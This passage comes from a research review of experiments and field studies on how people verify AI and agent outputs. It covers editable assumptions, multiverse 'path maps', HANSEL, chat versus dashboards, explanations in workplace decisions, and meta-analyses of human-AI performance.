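| Never completed correctly | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time | 543 s | 588 s | 658 s |

Participants eventually completed 101 of the 108 tasks, but the hints make this a poor measure of how well they checked the work. A better measure is how often they declared a task finished when it still contained an error, which happened 31 times. This was less common with the new tools, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). A drop from 13 of these mistakes in 36 tasks to eight would be valuable if it were real. A simple experiment would need about 160 people per tool, each doing one task, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

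The effects on how people felt were clearer. Participants felt more in control with both new tools and found it easier to correct the AI and verify its work, though the verification result was only just statistically significant. They found the amount of information more overwhelming in the phase-by-phase tool than in the chat.

It is uncertain how much of this came from the editable assumptions, because the new tools also let people edit the code and ask side questions about the data, which the chat tool did not. Participants asked 82 side questions, and many were frustrated that they could not edit the chat tool's code.

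Participants' comments suggest that the new tools could both help and hinder checking. One person noticed the "Unknown" genre in the column statistics shown by the phase-by-phase tool and immediately changed the assumption. Another said that with fixed assumptions they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But a third felt less need to check the result after inspecting every step, which is risky if each step looks reasonable and the mistake lies in how the steps fit together.

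A list of assumptions is also limited to the choices that the model identified as choices. If the model doesn't identify missing genres as a possibility, the list won't include an assumption about them. Even when the list does include one, it doesn't show the reader whether a different choice would have changed the result.

### Many defensible analyses of one question

Multiverse analysis tests how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst lists the reasonable options at each decision, runs the analysis with many combinations of them, and compares all the results. If the results agree, the conclusion doesn't depend much on those choices, but if they disagree, a single result may reflect the choices more than the data.

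Suppose a retailer wants to know whether a price cut raised sales. There are three reasonable ways to treat weeks with unusual sales and three reasonable sets of other influences to adjust for, which makes nine possible analyses. Their estimates of the effect on sales range from −4% to +4% in steps of one percentage point. The table shows the lowest, middle and highest estimates.

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
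|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated effect on sales** | −4% | 0% | +4% |
| Unusual weeks kept | | | ● |
| Unusual weeks limited to a maximum | | ● | |
| Unusual weeks removed | ● | | |
| No adjustment | | | ● |
| Adjusted for season | | ● | |
| Adjusted for season and advertising | ● | | |

An agent that ran only the last analysis could report a 4% rise without miscalculating anything. A manager who knew that a rival's temporary closure had caused the unusual weeks would reject that analysis, but might not think to ask how the agent had treated those weeks.

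Agentic Path Maps use a similar layout. Each column is one analysis, ordered from the smallest result to the largest. Each row is an option, with marks showing which analyses used it. Clicking on part of the display brings up a description of the choice and the reason for it, and the code for the selected analysis appears below.

### One extreme result or several

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the display with 48 novice analysts, who knew some statistics but lacked the expertise to build a multiverse analysis. The study used two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a capuchin monkey group affects its chances of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers used nine analyses specified by experts, with results ranging from negative to positive.

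Participants first stated their belief about the answer by placing a line on a scale and setting a range of plausible alternatives around it. They then reviewed results that the researchers described as AI-generated and, with those results hidden, stated their belief again. Everyone saw a single analysis for one question and several for the other. The single analysis was always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the question with several analyses, half of the participants saw all nine and half saw only the lowest, middle and highest.

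The main measure was weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice. The table gives the estimated changes, with intervals in brackets. These appear to be 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones.

| Outcome | Several analyses instead of one | Nine analyses instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
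| Distance from the median result, in standardised units | −0.95 (−1.78 to −0.10) | −0.45 (−1.66 to 0.77) |
| Width of the plausible range, as a share of the scale | +0.02 (−0.02 to 0.05) | +0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
| Review time | +138 s (103 to 173) | +26 s (−64 to 115) |
| Difficulty of the task (1–9) | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
| Difficulty due to the presentation (1–9) | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |
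| Useful mental effort (1–9) | +0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | −0.17 (−0.84 to 0.49) |

People who saw several analyses gave less weight to the extremes and ended up nearer the median. They also took over two minutes longer and found the task harder, though about two-thirds preferred this display.

Participants' plausible ranges hardly widened, which is surprising because the results differed on whether the effect was positive or negative. Seven participants said they had become less certain, but five said they anchored on the middle result, so some people may have replaced one anchor with another. The middle result is a safer anchor than an extreme one, but it is not necessarily correct, and the researchers acknowledge that a multiverse has no single correct conclusion.

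Few people thought of alternatives for themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific statistical model or additional variable. Ten others wanted to change the model or variables but didn't say how. One of the ten said they were too rusty to think of suitable methods. This is a problem for any display that relies on users to question an agent's choices, because they may sense that other choices exist without being able to name one.

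The comparison of three analyses with nine is inconclusive. Only 24 people saw each version, and every interval in the last column of the table includes zero, so nine analyses could be somewhat better or worse than three. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues see diminishing returns from showing more analyses and suggest that a small sample may be a good compromise. Showing only the lowest, middle and highest results would save reading time but not computing time, because the agent has to run all nine analyses to identify them.

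### Why the benefit may be smaller in practice

The experiment compared showing several analyses with showing the single least representative result. In the retailer example, the highest and lowest estimates are both 4 points from the median, but an analysis picked at random would be 20/9 = 2.2 points away on average. The result from an agent that usually made conventional choices might be even closer. The experiment therefore shows how a display can protect people from an unlucky result, but it probably exaggerates how much the display would help with a typical one.

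The figure of −0.28 also depends on which data the researchers kept. Weight of advice becomes erratic when a person's first belief is close to the result they see. Someone who starts at +3%, sees +4% and ends at +5% has moved 2 points towards advice that was 1 point away, so the score is 2. The researchers removed scores below −0.5 or above 1.5, which they had not planned in their preregistration, the public record of a study's methods made in advance. The decision is defensible, but a multiverse analysis would test the result both with and without those scores.

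The score also doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two conditions. The researchers measured movement towards the displayed result when people saw one analysis, but towards whichever value the person had moved towards when they saw several. Suppose this value was always one of the extremes, and a person starts at +2% and ends at +1%.

- If the person saw only the +4% result, the score is (1 − 2)/(4 − 2) = −0.5, because they moved away from it.
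- If they saw all nine results, the score is (1 − 2)/(−4 − 2) = 0.17, because they moved towards −4%.

Here, the difference in method raises the score for several analyses and hides some of their benefit. But the score also depends on the distance to the extreme. If the same person had moved up by one point, the score would have been 1/2 = 0.5. People who move towards the middle are usually moving towards the more distant extreme, so their movement counts for less. It is hard to know how these effects balance out.

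The distance between people's final beliefs and the median also improved, and this measure has neither of these problems with the score. The result supports the general conclusion, but it is less certain and shares the problem of the extreme comparison.

The experiment also did not reproduce the teacher's situation, because participants had no private information that made one of the analyses unsuitable. The researchers therefore could not test whether the display helped anyone find the analysis that suited their needs. They could do this by telling each participant a relevant fact, such as the reason for the unusual weeks, and counting how many reject the results that ignore it. Such a test would also expose the danger that people will use the display to choose the result they already favour. One participant picked the analysis that best matched their beliefs.

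Human experts specified all nine analyses. An agent that chose its own alternative analyses might include poor ones, so the reader would have to judge whether each was defensible as well as what the results meant together.

### Evidence that people can inspect and change

While a path map shows what an agent could have done differently, *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) made it easier to check what an agent had done. The paper focuses on agents that search the web, which produce long logs full of failed attempts and dead ends. In 96 of these logs, agents took an average of 12 steps, but only about three mattered for checking the answer.

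HANSEL uses a language model to select the web pages an agent relied on. It reopens them with the agent's searches and filters applied and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a different city. The user could see the wrong location on the page, correct it there and get new results without setting the other filters again.

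Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with a standard interface that linked to the agent's sources. Half the answers were wrong. Both interfaces included the agent's full list of steps, and people could also search the web.

| | Standard interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the final answer was right | 168 s | 130 s |
| Effort, when the final answer was right (1–7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
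| Confidence in the final answer (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Right in the end when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Right in the end when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |

HANSEL clearly made checking faster and easier. Its effect on accuracy is uncertain, because people gave only four more right answers in 56 attempts (p = 0.29). They became much more confident but still failed to correct about a third of the agent's errors. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants used the highlighted pages to start their own investigation, while others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions.

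HANSEL's selection of pages could also mislead people. In a separate test, it left out about one in seven of the pages that human reviewers considered relevant, so a person who looks only at the selected pages could miss an error on one of the others.

A data agent could apply the same idea by showing the filtered table behind a result and letting the user change the filter. This would help users who suspect that a filter is wrong, but it would help less with users who have not thought of a better one. Showing those users a set of alternative analyses could help.

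### Asking questions or looking at the data

People who get an analysis through chat may see only the figures in the model's replies, while a dashboard keeps more of the data on the screen. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used either a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, an older model, or a dashboard of the same factory data for three progressively harder tasks.

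| | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chat | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest task | 93.3% | 85.7% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle task | 86.6% | 82.7% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest task | 47.0% | 50.2% | 380 s | 339 s |

Managers found the work less demanding with chat, but this advantage shrank by more than half between the easiest and hardest tasks. Chat was faster only for the easiest task. Using chat made no significant difference to overall accuracy. In the hardest task, people using chat still felt less burdened but were no more accurate.

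Figliè and colleagues suggest that people struggle to compare many figures across a conversation, whereas a dashboard keeps them visible together. However, the tasks always came in the same order, so people had more practice by the time they reached the hardest one. They may simply have needed longer to learn the dashboard.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about catching an AI's mistakes, because the researchers did not plant any in the chatbot's answers. They asked managers how willing they would be to act on what they had seen. Managers were no more willing to rely on chat alone than on the dashboard alone, but they were more willing to rely on chat if they could first verify its information with another analytical tool (p = 0.009). This was one of three questions about intentions, so the result is only a hint that people see chat as a convenient starting point that needs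 checking elsewhere.

### Faster checking and fewer errors

None of these experiments showed a reliable drop in the number of wrong analyses people accepted. Path maps came closest, by reducing the influence of extreme results, but they made the work slower and harder. Editable assumptions, HANSEL and chat mainly improved the experience of doing the work, and their effects on errors were too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance. Detailed SQL explanations took more time without improving judgement.

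Better displays can help people who already know there is an error to find. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about what coding agents had done, where errors had occurred and what had caused them. They answered more accurately and quickly with a visual display of an agent's actions than with its ordinary log. But participants who were asked where an error had occurred knew that there was one, which an analyst with a plausible result does not know.

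*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is designed to supply that prompt. The system monitors a data science agent, summarises its log at five levels of detail and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. In a study with 15 people, those who used it finished in 17 minutes on average, 35% and 9% faster than people in the two comparison groups, and felt more confident about their results. The speed advantage is uncertain with so few people in three groups, and greater confidence is helpful only if the results are sound.

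The team's earlier interviews with seven data scientists suggest why warnings might matter more than a better-organised log. Three did not inspect every intermediate step and relied on the tool unless its output seemed incorrect. Someone who works this way would have no reason to open even a clear log when an agent has dropped a year of data and returned a plausible total.

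## Evidence from workplaces and everyday use

Unlike participants in most of the experiments described so far, people at work know their subject, use the same tool for months and are accountable for the results. Field studies can detect influences that short experiments miss, such as a tool's reputation among colleagues or changes in how people check its output as they gain practice.

Field studies often lack a known right answer, so researchers can count how often people follow a model but not how often they should have. Many also lack random assignment, which makes it hard to separate a tool's effect from the habits of the people who choose to use it.

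### Stocking shops with a readable or an opaque algorithm

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large fashion company, described in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in a summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. Employees called allocators decided how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of these decisions, they received advice from an interpretable algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the advice came from an opaque machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

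In a hypothetical example, a shop sold 10, 12 and then 20 of a certain handbag in the last three weeks, and a readable algorithm gives those weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It recommends 2 + 3.6 + 10 = 15.6, or 16 bags. The allocator can see that the last week accounts for most of this, decides that a local festival must have caused the jump, and sends only 12. The shop avoids unsold stock if the allocator is right, but runs out if demand was really growing. An opaque model might also recommend 16, but the allocator couldn't see the calculation and question it.

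Allocators accepted the opaque algorithm's recommendations more often and got better results from them. When they overruled the readable algorithm, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue, even where the two algorithms performed about equally well.

To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They concluded that allocators were prone to "overconfident troubleshooting", which means rejecting advice because they overestimated their understanding of complex processes. Allocators made up stories about how the inputs had led to the recommendation, then relied on those stories to overrule it. A second possible reason was that allocators knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, which reassured them when they were uncertain.

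The experiment measured acceptance and sales, but the reasons for them came from a few employees' accounts. Besides being harder to read, the opaque model had more data and the backing of colleagues. If that backing made the difference, a readable algorithm that colleagues had helped to test might have done just as well. Sales figures also can't show which individual decisions were mistakes, because nobody knows how many bags a shop would have sold with a different delivery.

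Other research supports the idea that people's knowledge can interfere with their use of algorithms. In another field experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022) found that explanations based on a model's inputs let people's existing beliefs influence how they judged its predictions, which led to confirmation bias. *Algorithm Augmented Work*, which studied corporate IT support workers, proposes that experience makes people better at spotting inaccurate predictions but also more averse to accurate ones. On this theory, people with moderate experience should work best with an algorithm.

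In the apartment-price experiments, by contrast, people who could see a model's coefficients corrected its inflated predictions less. These participants were laypeople with little basis for an alternative explanation, whereas the allocators already had one. Seeing how the model worked led to worse decisions in both cases, because the laypeople corrected the apartment model's mistakes too little and the allocators overrode stock advice that usually needed no correction.

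### Screening innovations with or without written reasons

MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social enterprises, received 531 applications for its 2024 health-equity challenge. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) picked 48 of them at random and asked 228 people to decide which should go on to outside judges. Seventy-two of these people were experts, meaning staff, reviewers and others connected with the organisation, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates.

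Each person screened 10 to 30 applications, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each. The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the application, or that recommendation with written reasons for it. Three of the five criteria were factual, such as whether the product had at least reached the prototype stage. The other two were matters of opinion, such as whether the application was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time.

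The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation. People in the first column never saw the recommendation, so their figures show how often people would have made the same choice anyway.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject (28 applications) | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Pass (20 applications) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
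| All 48 | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation itself, which raised overall agreement by 19 percentage points. Adding reasons raised it by two more. The reasons mattered most when GPT-4 rejected an application on a matter of opinion. People followed those rejections 12 points more often when they came with reasons. For rejections on factual grounds, the reasons made no significant difference. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a screener can look up whether a prototype exists but not whether an idea is good enough. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

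The extra agreement did not improve decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the experiment, reported that both groups with AI outperformed people without it, but that adding reasons to the recommendations brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions, and the reasons led people to reject more ideas that an independent panel of experts would have put forward. The two accounts disagree about whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI, but the reasons did not help in either.

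The panel's verdict is a useful standard, but it is still an opinion about ideas whose success nobody yet knows. The researchers rejected any application that GPT-4 scored below 75% on any criterion. They chose this cut-off, which they call somewhat arbitrary, because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. GPT-4 could therefore write a fluent case for rejecting an application that would have passed with a slightly lower cut-off.

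According to the newer version, people let persuasive text take the place of their own checking. This is an inference, and the time limit makes a simpler explanation possible. A rationale was around 200 words long, which takes most of a minute to read, yet people took no longer to decide when they had one, so any time they spent reading it left less for the application. People who clicked the mouse more after a factual rejection were also more likely to overrule it, especially when they had seen reasons. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation and were looking for evidence against it.

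### Why acceptance moved in opposite directions

Allocators followed a readable algorithm less than an opaque one, while screeners followed a recommendation more when it came with reasons. The kind of explanation may account for this difference. A weighted average shows allocators the parts of a calculation but leaves them to interpret it, so they can easily arrive at an interpretation that contradicts the advice. Screeners given a written rationale already have an interpretation, and with only two and a half minutes they have little time to think of another.

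Expertise is a less likely explanation. Allocators made such decisions for a living, but Lane and colleagues found similar effects in experts and students. Differences in study design may matter more. Lane and colleagues gave people the same recommendations with and without reasons, which isolates the effect of the text much better than comparing two different algorithms.

Neither kind of explanation helped people choose which advice to reject. Allocators overruled too much good advice, and screeners accepted bad advice that they might otherwise have overruled. Decisions improved in neither setting, but a company that measured only how often people accepted advice would conclude that explanations failed in the shops and succeeded in the screening.

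### Questions and objections in real conversations

In ordinary conversations with a language model, no researcher sets the task or warns people to look for mistakes. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 answers from such conversations, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people agreed to contribute. The study's ShareChat conversations were with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The most recent conversations in the study were from October 2025.

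A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sorted the users' messages into four groups:

| Label | What the user did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Asked for evidence, grounds or confirmation | "What is your source?" |
| Challenging | Disputed the answer or offered a correction | "The notice says Monday" |
| Accepting | Carried on without visibly questioning the answer | A request for the next step |
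| Not qualifying | Sent an unrelated or unclear reply, or had no claim to check | A new topic |

Setting aside the last group left 368,644 replies. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them.

How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Heavy questioning was more common in conversations that began with a request for technical help or information than in those about writing. Users who had just questioned one answer were much more likely to question the next, but mostly because some conversations contained a lot of questioning throughout.

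Users had little to inspect, because about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority but only 1.3% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals was right in only about two-thirds of the cases a reviewer examined. Even after correction for these errors, appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

Biswas and Lin then looked at which kinds of answers users questioned, controlling for topic, length, model and position in the conversation. Users checked answers slightly more often when the model expressed uncertainty. If they normally checked 10 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 11 when the answer sounded unsure. After refusals, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was roughly twice as high. Users also questioned answers with links more often, but the links may not have caused the doubt, because models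 may provide them mostly when a claim is disputed or important.

Visible reasoning traces were not consistently associated with how users responded. In ShareChat they were associated more with challenging than with checking, while in WildChat they were associated more with checking. In general, the wording and format of an answer only weakly predicted what the user would do next. Predictions from these features scored 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored only slightly higher, at 0.592.

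These figures describe only visible reactions, and the labels are imperfect. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many cases the software missed. A user who silently compared an answer with a spreadsheet before moving on counts as accepting it, and the study leaves out answers that received no reply. The researchers also did not establish which answers were correct, so it is unknown how many of the wrong answers were among the 28.7% that users questioned.

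### An AI companion for security analysts

The best example of reliance developing over months comes from a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible network attacks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork there. Two doctoral students took jobs as analysts, learned the work and built an AI agent to help with it.

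Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but an analyst has to collect evidence from several systems before closing one. In a typical case, the work goes like this:

1. Look up an outside address in threat databases to see whether it is known to be malicious.
2. Search the university's logs for the internal machine that contacted it.
3. Find out which device was using that machine's network address at the time.
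4. Look up the owner of the device.

The agent carries out these steps and drafts a report, and the analyst decides what to do. The agent can look things up but can't change anything in the centre's systems. Each step depends on the one before, so a small mistake can affect later steps. For instance, devices use the same network address at different times, so a search for the wrong hour could point to the wrong person.

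The researchers saw that the analysts, who remained responsible for their decisions, wanted evidence they could verify. The agent therefore presented its findings in the format analysts used when working by hand. After feedback from the analysts, the researchers changed the layout of the agent's reports and had it attach a screenshot of the source page for each lookup. Analysts could also rewrite the agent's instructions, for example to change the order of the investigation or the amount of raw data in the report.

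A screenshot lets an analyst confirm a result without repeating the search. This reduces the effort of checking, in line with Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory. Screenshots are less useful for noticing a search that the agent never ran.

At first, only the two researchers used the agent. Once they were comfortable closing alerts with its help, they offered it to a small group of experienced analysts for voluntary use during the last four months. When analysts used the agent, they reused its output in their final reports more than 90% of the time. Banstola and colleagues report that adoption increased once the output was easier to verify, and that analysts who did more to shape the agent's behaviour grew more comfortable trusting it.

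The logs and final reports record what analysts reused, but the causes are harder to establish. The improvements came while analysts were also gaining practice, and those who already liked the agent may have been the most willing to customise it. Two of the agent's designers were also the analysts' colleagues, which could have built trust, as colleagues' involvement seems to have done at Tapestry.

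High reuse could also hide missed attacks, because most alerts are harmless. If 95 of 100 alerts are harmless and an agent calls all 100 harmless, analysts who reuse every report would be right 95 times but miss all five attacks.

The most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time on each alert, although this figure compares recorded times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. The centre also trains students, and *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that junior staff who hand routine work to AI can lose the practice that teaches them to recognise wrong output. The analysts who tried the agent had already learned to collect the evidence themselves, so their experience can't show how well a newcomer would check its reports.

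## What the pooled experiments show

The experiments described so far have produced conflicting results on whether explanations improve decisions, and many had too few participants to detect a modest effect. A meta-analysis pools the results of separate experiments to estimate an average effect and to see where it is larger or smaller. Researchers have done meta-analyses on people working with AI in general and on explanations in particular.

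### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

Researchers first set rules for which studies to include, then search for studies that meet them. One experiment may report accuracy and another a quality rating, so they convert every result to a common scale. A usual choice is Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score with the treatment − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

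The standard deviation describes how much scores vary from person to person. Suppose 20 people judge loan applications alone and get 60% right on average, while another 20 work with an AI and get 66%. If the standard deviation is 10 points in both groups, the standardized difference is 6/10 = 0.6, and the correction for having only 40 people lowers it to 0.59. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the same gain would be an effect of about 0.3.

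The researchers then average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For example, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) gave 15.7% of the total weight to a comparison involving 312 people and 4.3% to one involving 23.

### Better than the person, or better than both

If the AI in the loan example scores 70% alone, people do better with it than without it, but worse than the AI alone. The experiment therefore shows augmentation, which means the person and AI together beat the person alone. Synergy would require them to beat the AI as well. With the same standard deviation, *g* for synergy is about (66 − 70)/10 = −0.4.

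*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. Many experiments tested several versions of a system, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes.

| | Effect sizes | Augmentation (*g*) | Synergy (*g*) |
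|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better than the person alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Choosing an option or giving a number | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| No explanation shown | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people worked with an AI that was 73% accurate. When they identified birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When they looked for fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's own score. The researchers suggest that people who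 are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it.

Neither showing an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to augmentation or synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore advise researchers to put less emphasis on explanations and study other influences, such as the type of task, how well each partner performs alone and how they divide the work.

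The evidence for this advice is weaker than the large number of effect sizes suggests. If the estimates with and without explanations were independent, their confidence intervals would be consistent with explanations changing augmentation by between about −0.20 and +0.14. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The evidence for dividing the work was also limited in 2024. It consisted of only four effect sizes from three experiments, and their average synergy of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance.

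### A meta-analysis run by AI agents

The same three researchers have since built a system that repeats the analysis for generative AI and updates itself as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results as of October 26, 2026. AI agents followed citations from an initial set of papers to 15,495 records, read the abstracts and kept 2,403. They then read the full papers and included 420, from which they extracted 1,955 effect sizes.

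| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (*g*) | 0.64, from 370 effect sizes | 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes |
| Synergy (*g*) | −0.23, from 370 effect sizes | −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |
| Explanations and augmentation | No significant difference | Greater with explanations (p = 0.002) |

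The main results closely match those of the 2024 analysis, although the two analyses share almost no studies. Both averages for augmentation may be too high, because gains tended to be larger in smaller experiments. This pattern can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

A second agent, built on a model from a different company, checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Because the check covered only 30 papers, up to about 10% of all papers could still contain such errors.

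The new result is the link between explanations and augmentation. The text gives a p-value for this link but no effect size, so readers cannot tell whether the difference is large enough to matter. With this many effect sizes pooled, even a modest difference could be statistically significant. *AutoAnalysis* reports no corresponding link between explanations and synergy. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with more augmentation and more synergy, although the evidence for synergy was weaker (p = 0.031).

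### Why the two analyses disagree about explanations

The two analyses disagree even when they use the same baseline. The 2024 paper concentrates on synergy and the newer result is about augmentation, but the 2024 paper also tested augmentation and found almost the same average with explanations (0.62) as without them (0.65). The choice of baseline does affect which studies each analysis could include. About 91% of the effect sizes in AutoAnalysis come without a score for the AI alone, so the 2024 rules would have excluded them.

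The AI systems are a more plausible reason, because generative models can argue for their answers in prose. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, such arguments raised accuracy on law-school questions but not on visual puzzles. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected in 2024 that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this. AutoAnalysis does not test it either, because it includes only generative AI.

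The tasks differ as well. Tasks in which people chose an option or gave a number produced 91% of the 2024 effect sizes. The starting set for AutoAnalysis drew on reviews of education, programming, medicine and creative work. This mixture could produce a correlation between explanations and the benefit of AI help even if explanations had no effect. Suppose the effect of AI help is 0.8 on decisions and 0.4 on creative tasks, with or without an explanation. If 70% of the results with explanations came from decisions, they would average 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. If only 30% of the results without explanations came from decisions, they would average 0.52, and explanations would appear to add 0.16.

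These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. In AutoAnalysis, AI help was more useful when the AI was better than the person, and this happened mostly in decision tasks. The paper does not report how often explanations accompanied each kind of task. It examined each feature of the experiments on its own, so it could not separate the effect of explanations from that of the tasks. AutoAnalysis states that these comparisons do not establish causes. The 2024 analysis has the same limitation, which could equally have hidden a benefit of explanations.

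The definition of an explanation may matter too. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues recorded only whether participants received an explanation of the model's output. The AutoAnalysis paper does not define the term, and generative AI makes it hard to decide which outputs count as explained. A chatbot asked for a diagnosis often volunteers its reasons, while a tool that drafts advertisements usually produces only the text. If the agents counted any answer with reasons as explained, the answers in that category may also have been longer or better than the rest.

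The link between explanations and augmentation is probably more than noise, though the explanations may not have caused it. The researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, which increases the risk of a false positive. But a p-value of 0.002 would still be significant at the 0.05 level after a strict Bonferroni adjustment for up to 25 comparisons, since 0.05/25 = 0.002.

### The same AI with and without an explanation

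A better way to isolate the effect of explanations is to compare people who saw only an AI's answer with people in the same experiment who also saw an explanation, since both groups then have the same task and the same AI. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues did this in their 2022 meta-analysis of nine articles. Across the eleven comparisons that isolated the explanation, the average effect was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30).

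Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, but only two of the 11 comparisons tested them, and both effects were close to zero. Leaving out those two comparisons, with the other weights unchanged, would raise this average only to about 0.09.

People who saw an AI's answer and an explanation did much better than people who had no AI, with an average effect of 0.59. That comparison mostly measures the value of the answer rather than the explanation. The benefit was 0.72 for tasks with text and only 0.01 for tasks with tables. The table result is limited evidence about data analysis because it came from just two articles, mostly about predicting what defendants would do, and an AI often has little advantage over people on such tasks.

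*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) repeated the comparison with three times as many articles. All 7,706 participants had help from an AI on tasks with right and wrong answers, and some also saw an explanation.

| Studies included | Effect of adding an explanation (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
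| All except those with a high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Only those with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The average benefit is tiny. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues used to isolate explanations, standard deviations ranged from about 5 to 12 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would raise accuracy by between half a point and one point. Even this estimate may be too high, because the four studies with the highest risk of bias reported an average effect of 0.28. Studies had a higher risk of bias if, for example, they did not describe how they assigned people to groups or if they excluded many participants afterwards.

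Only feature attributions had a significant benefit, but this does not show that they work better than examples or counterfactuals. The differences between the three types were not significant (p = 0.49), and the intervals for the other two are wide enough to include the same benefit.

An average benefit of 0.09 also fits the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which could not have distinguished an effect that small from zero. Whether it fits AutoAnalysis is less clear, because that paper's text gives no effect size to compare. A direct test would use only generative-AI experiments that showed the same answers with and without an explanation, as Kim and colleagues' study of explanations and sources did.

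### Helpful and harmful designs in one average

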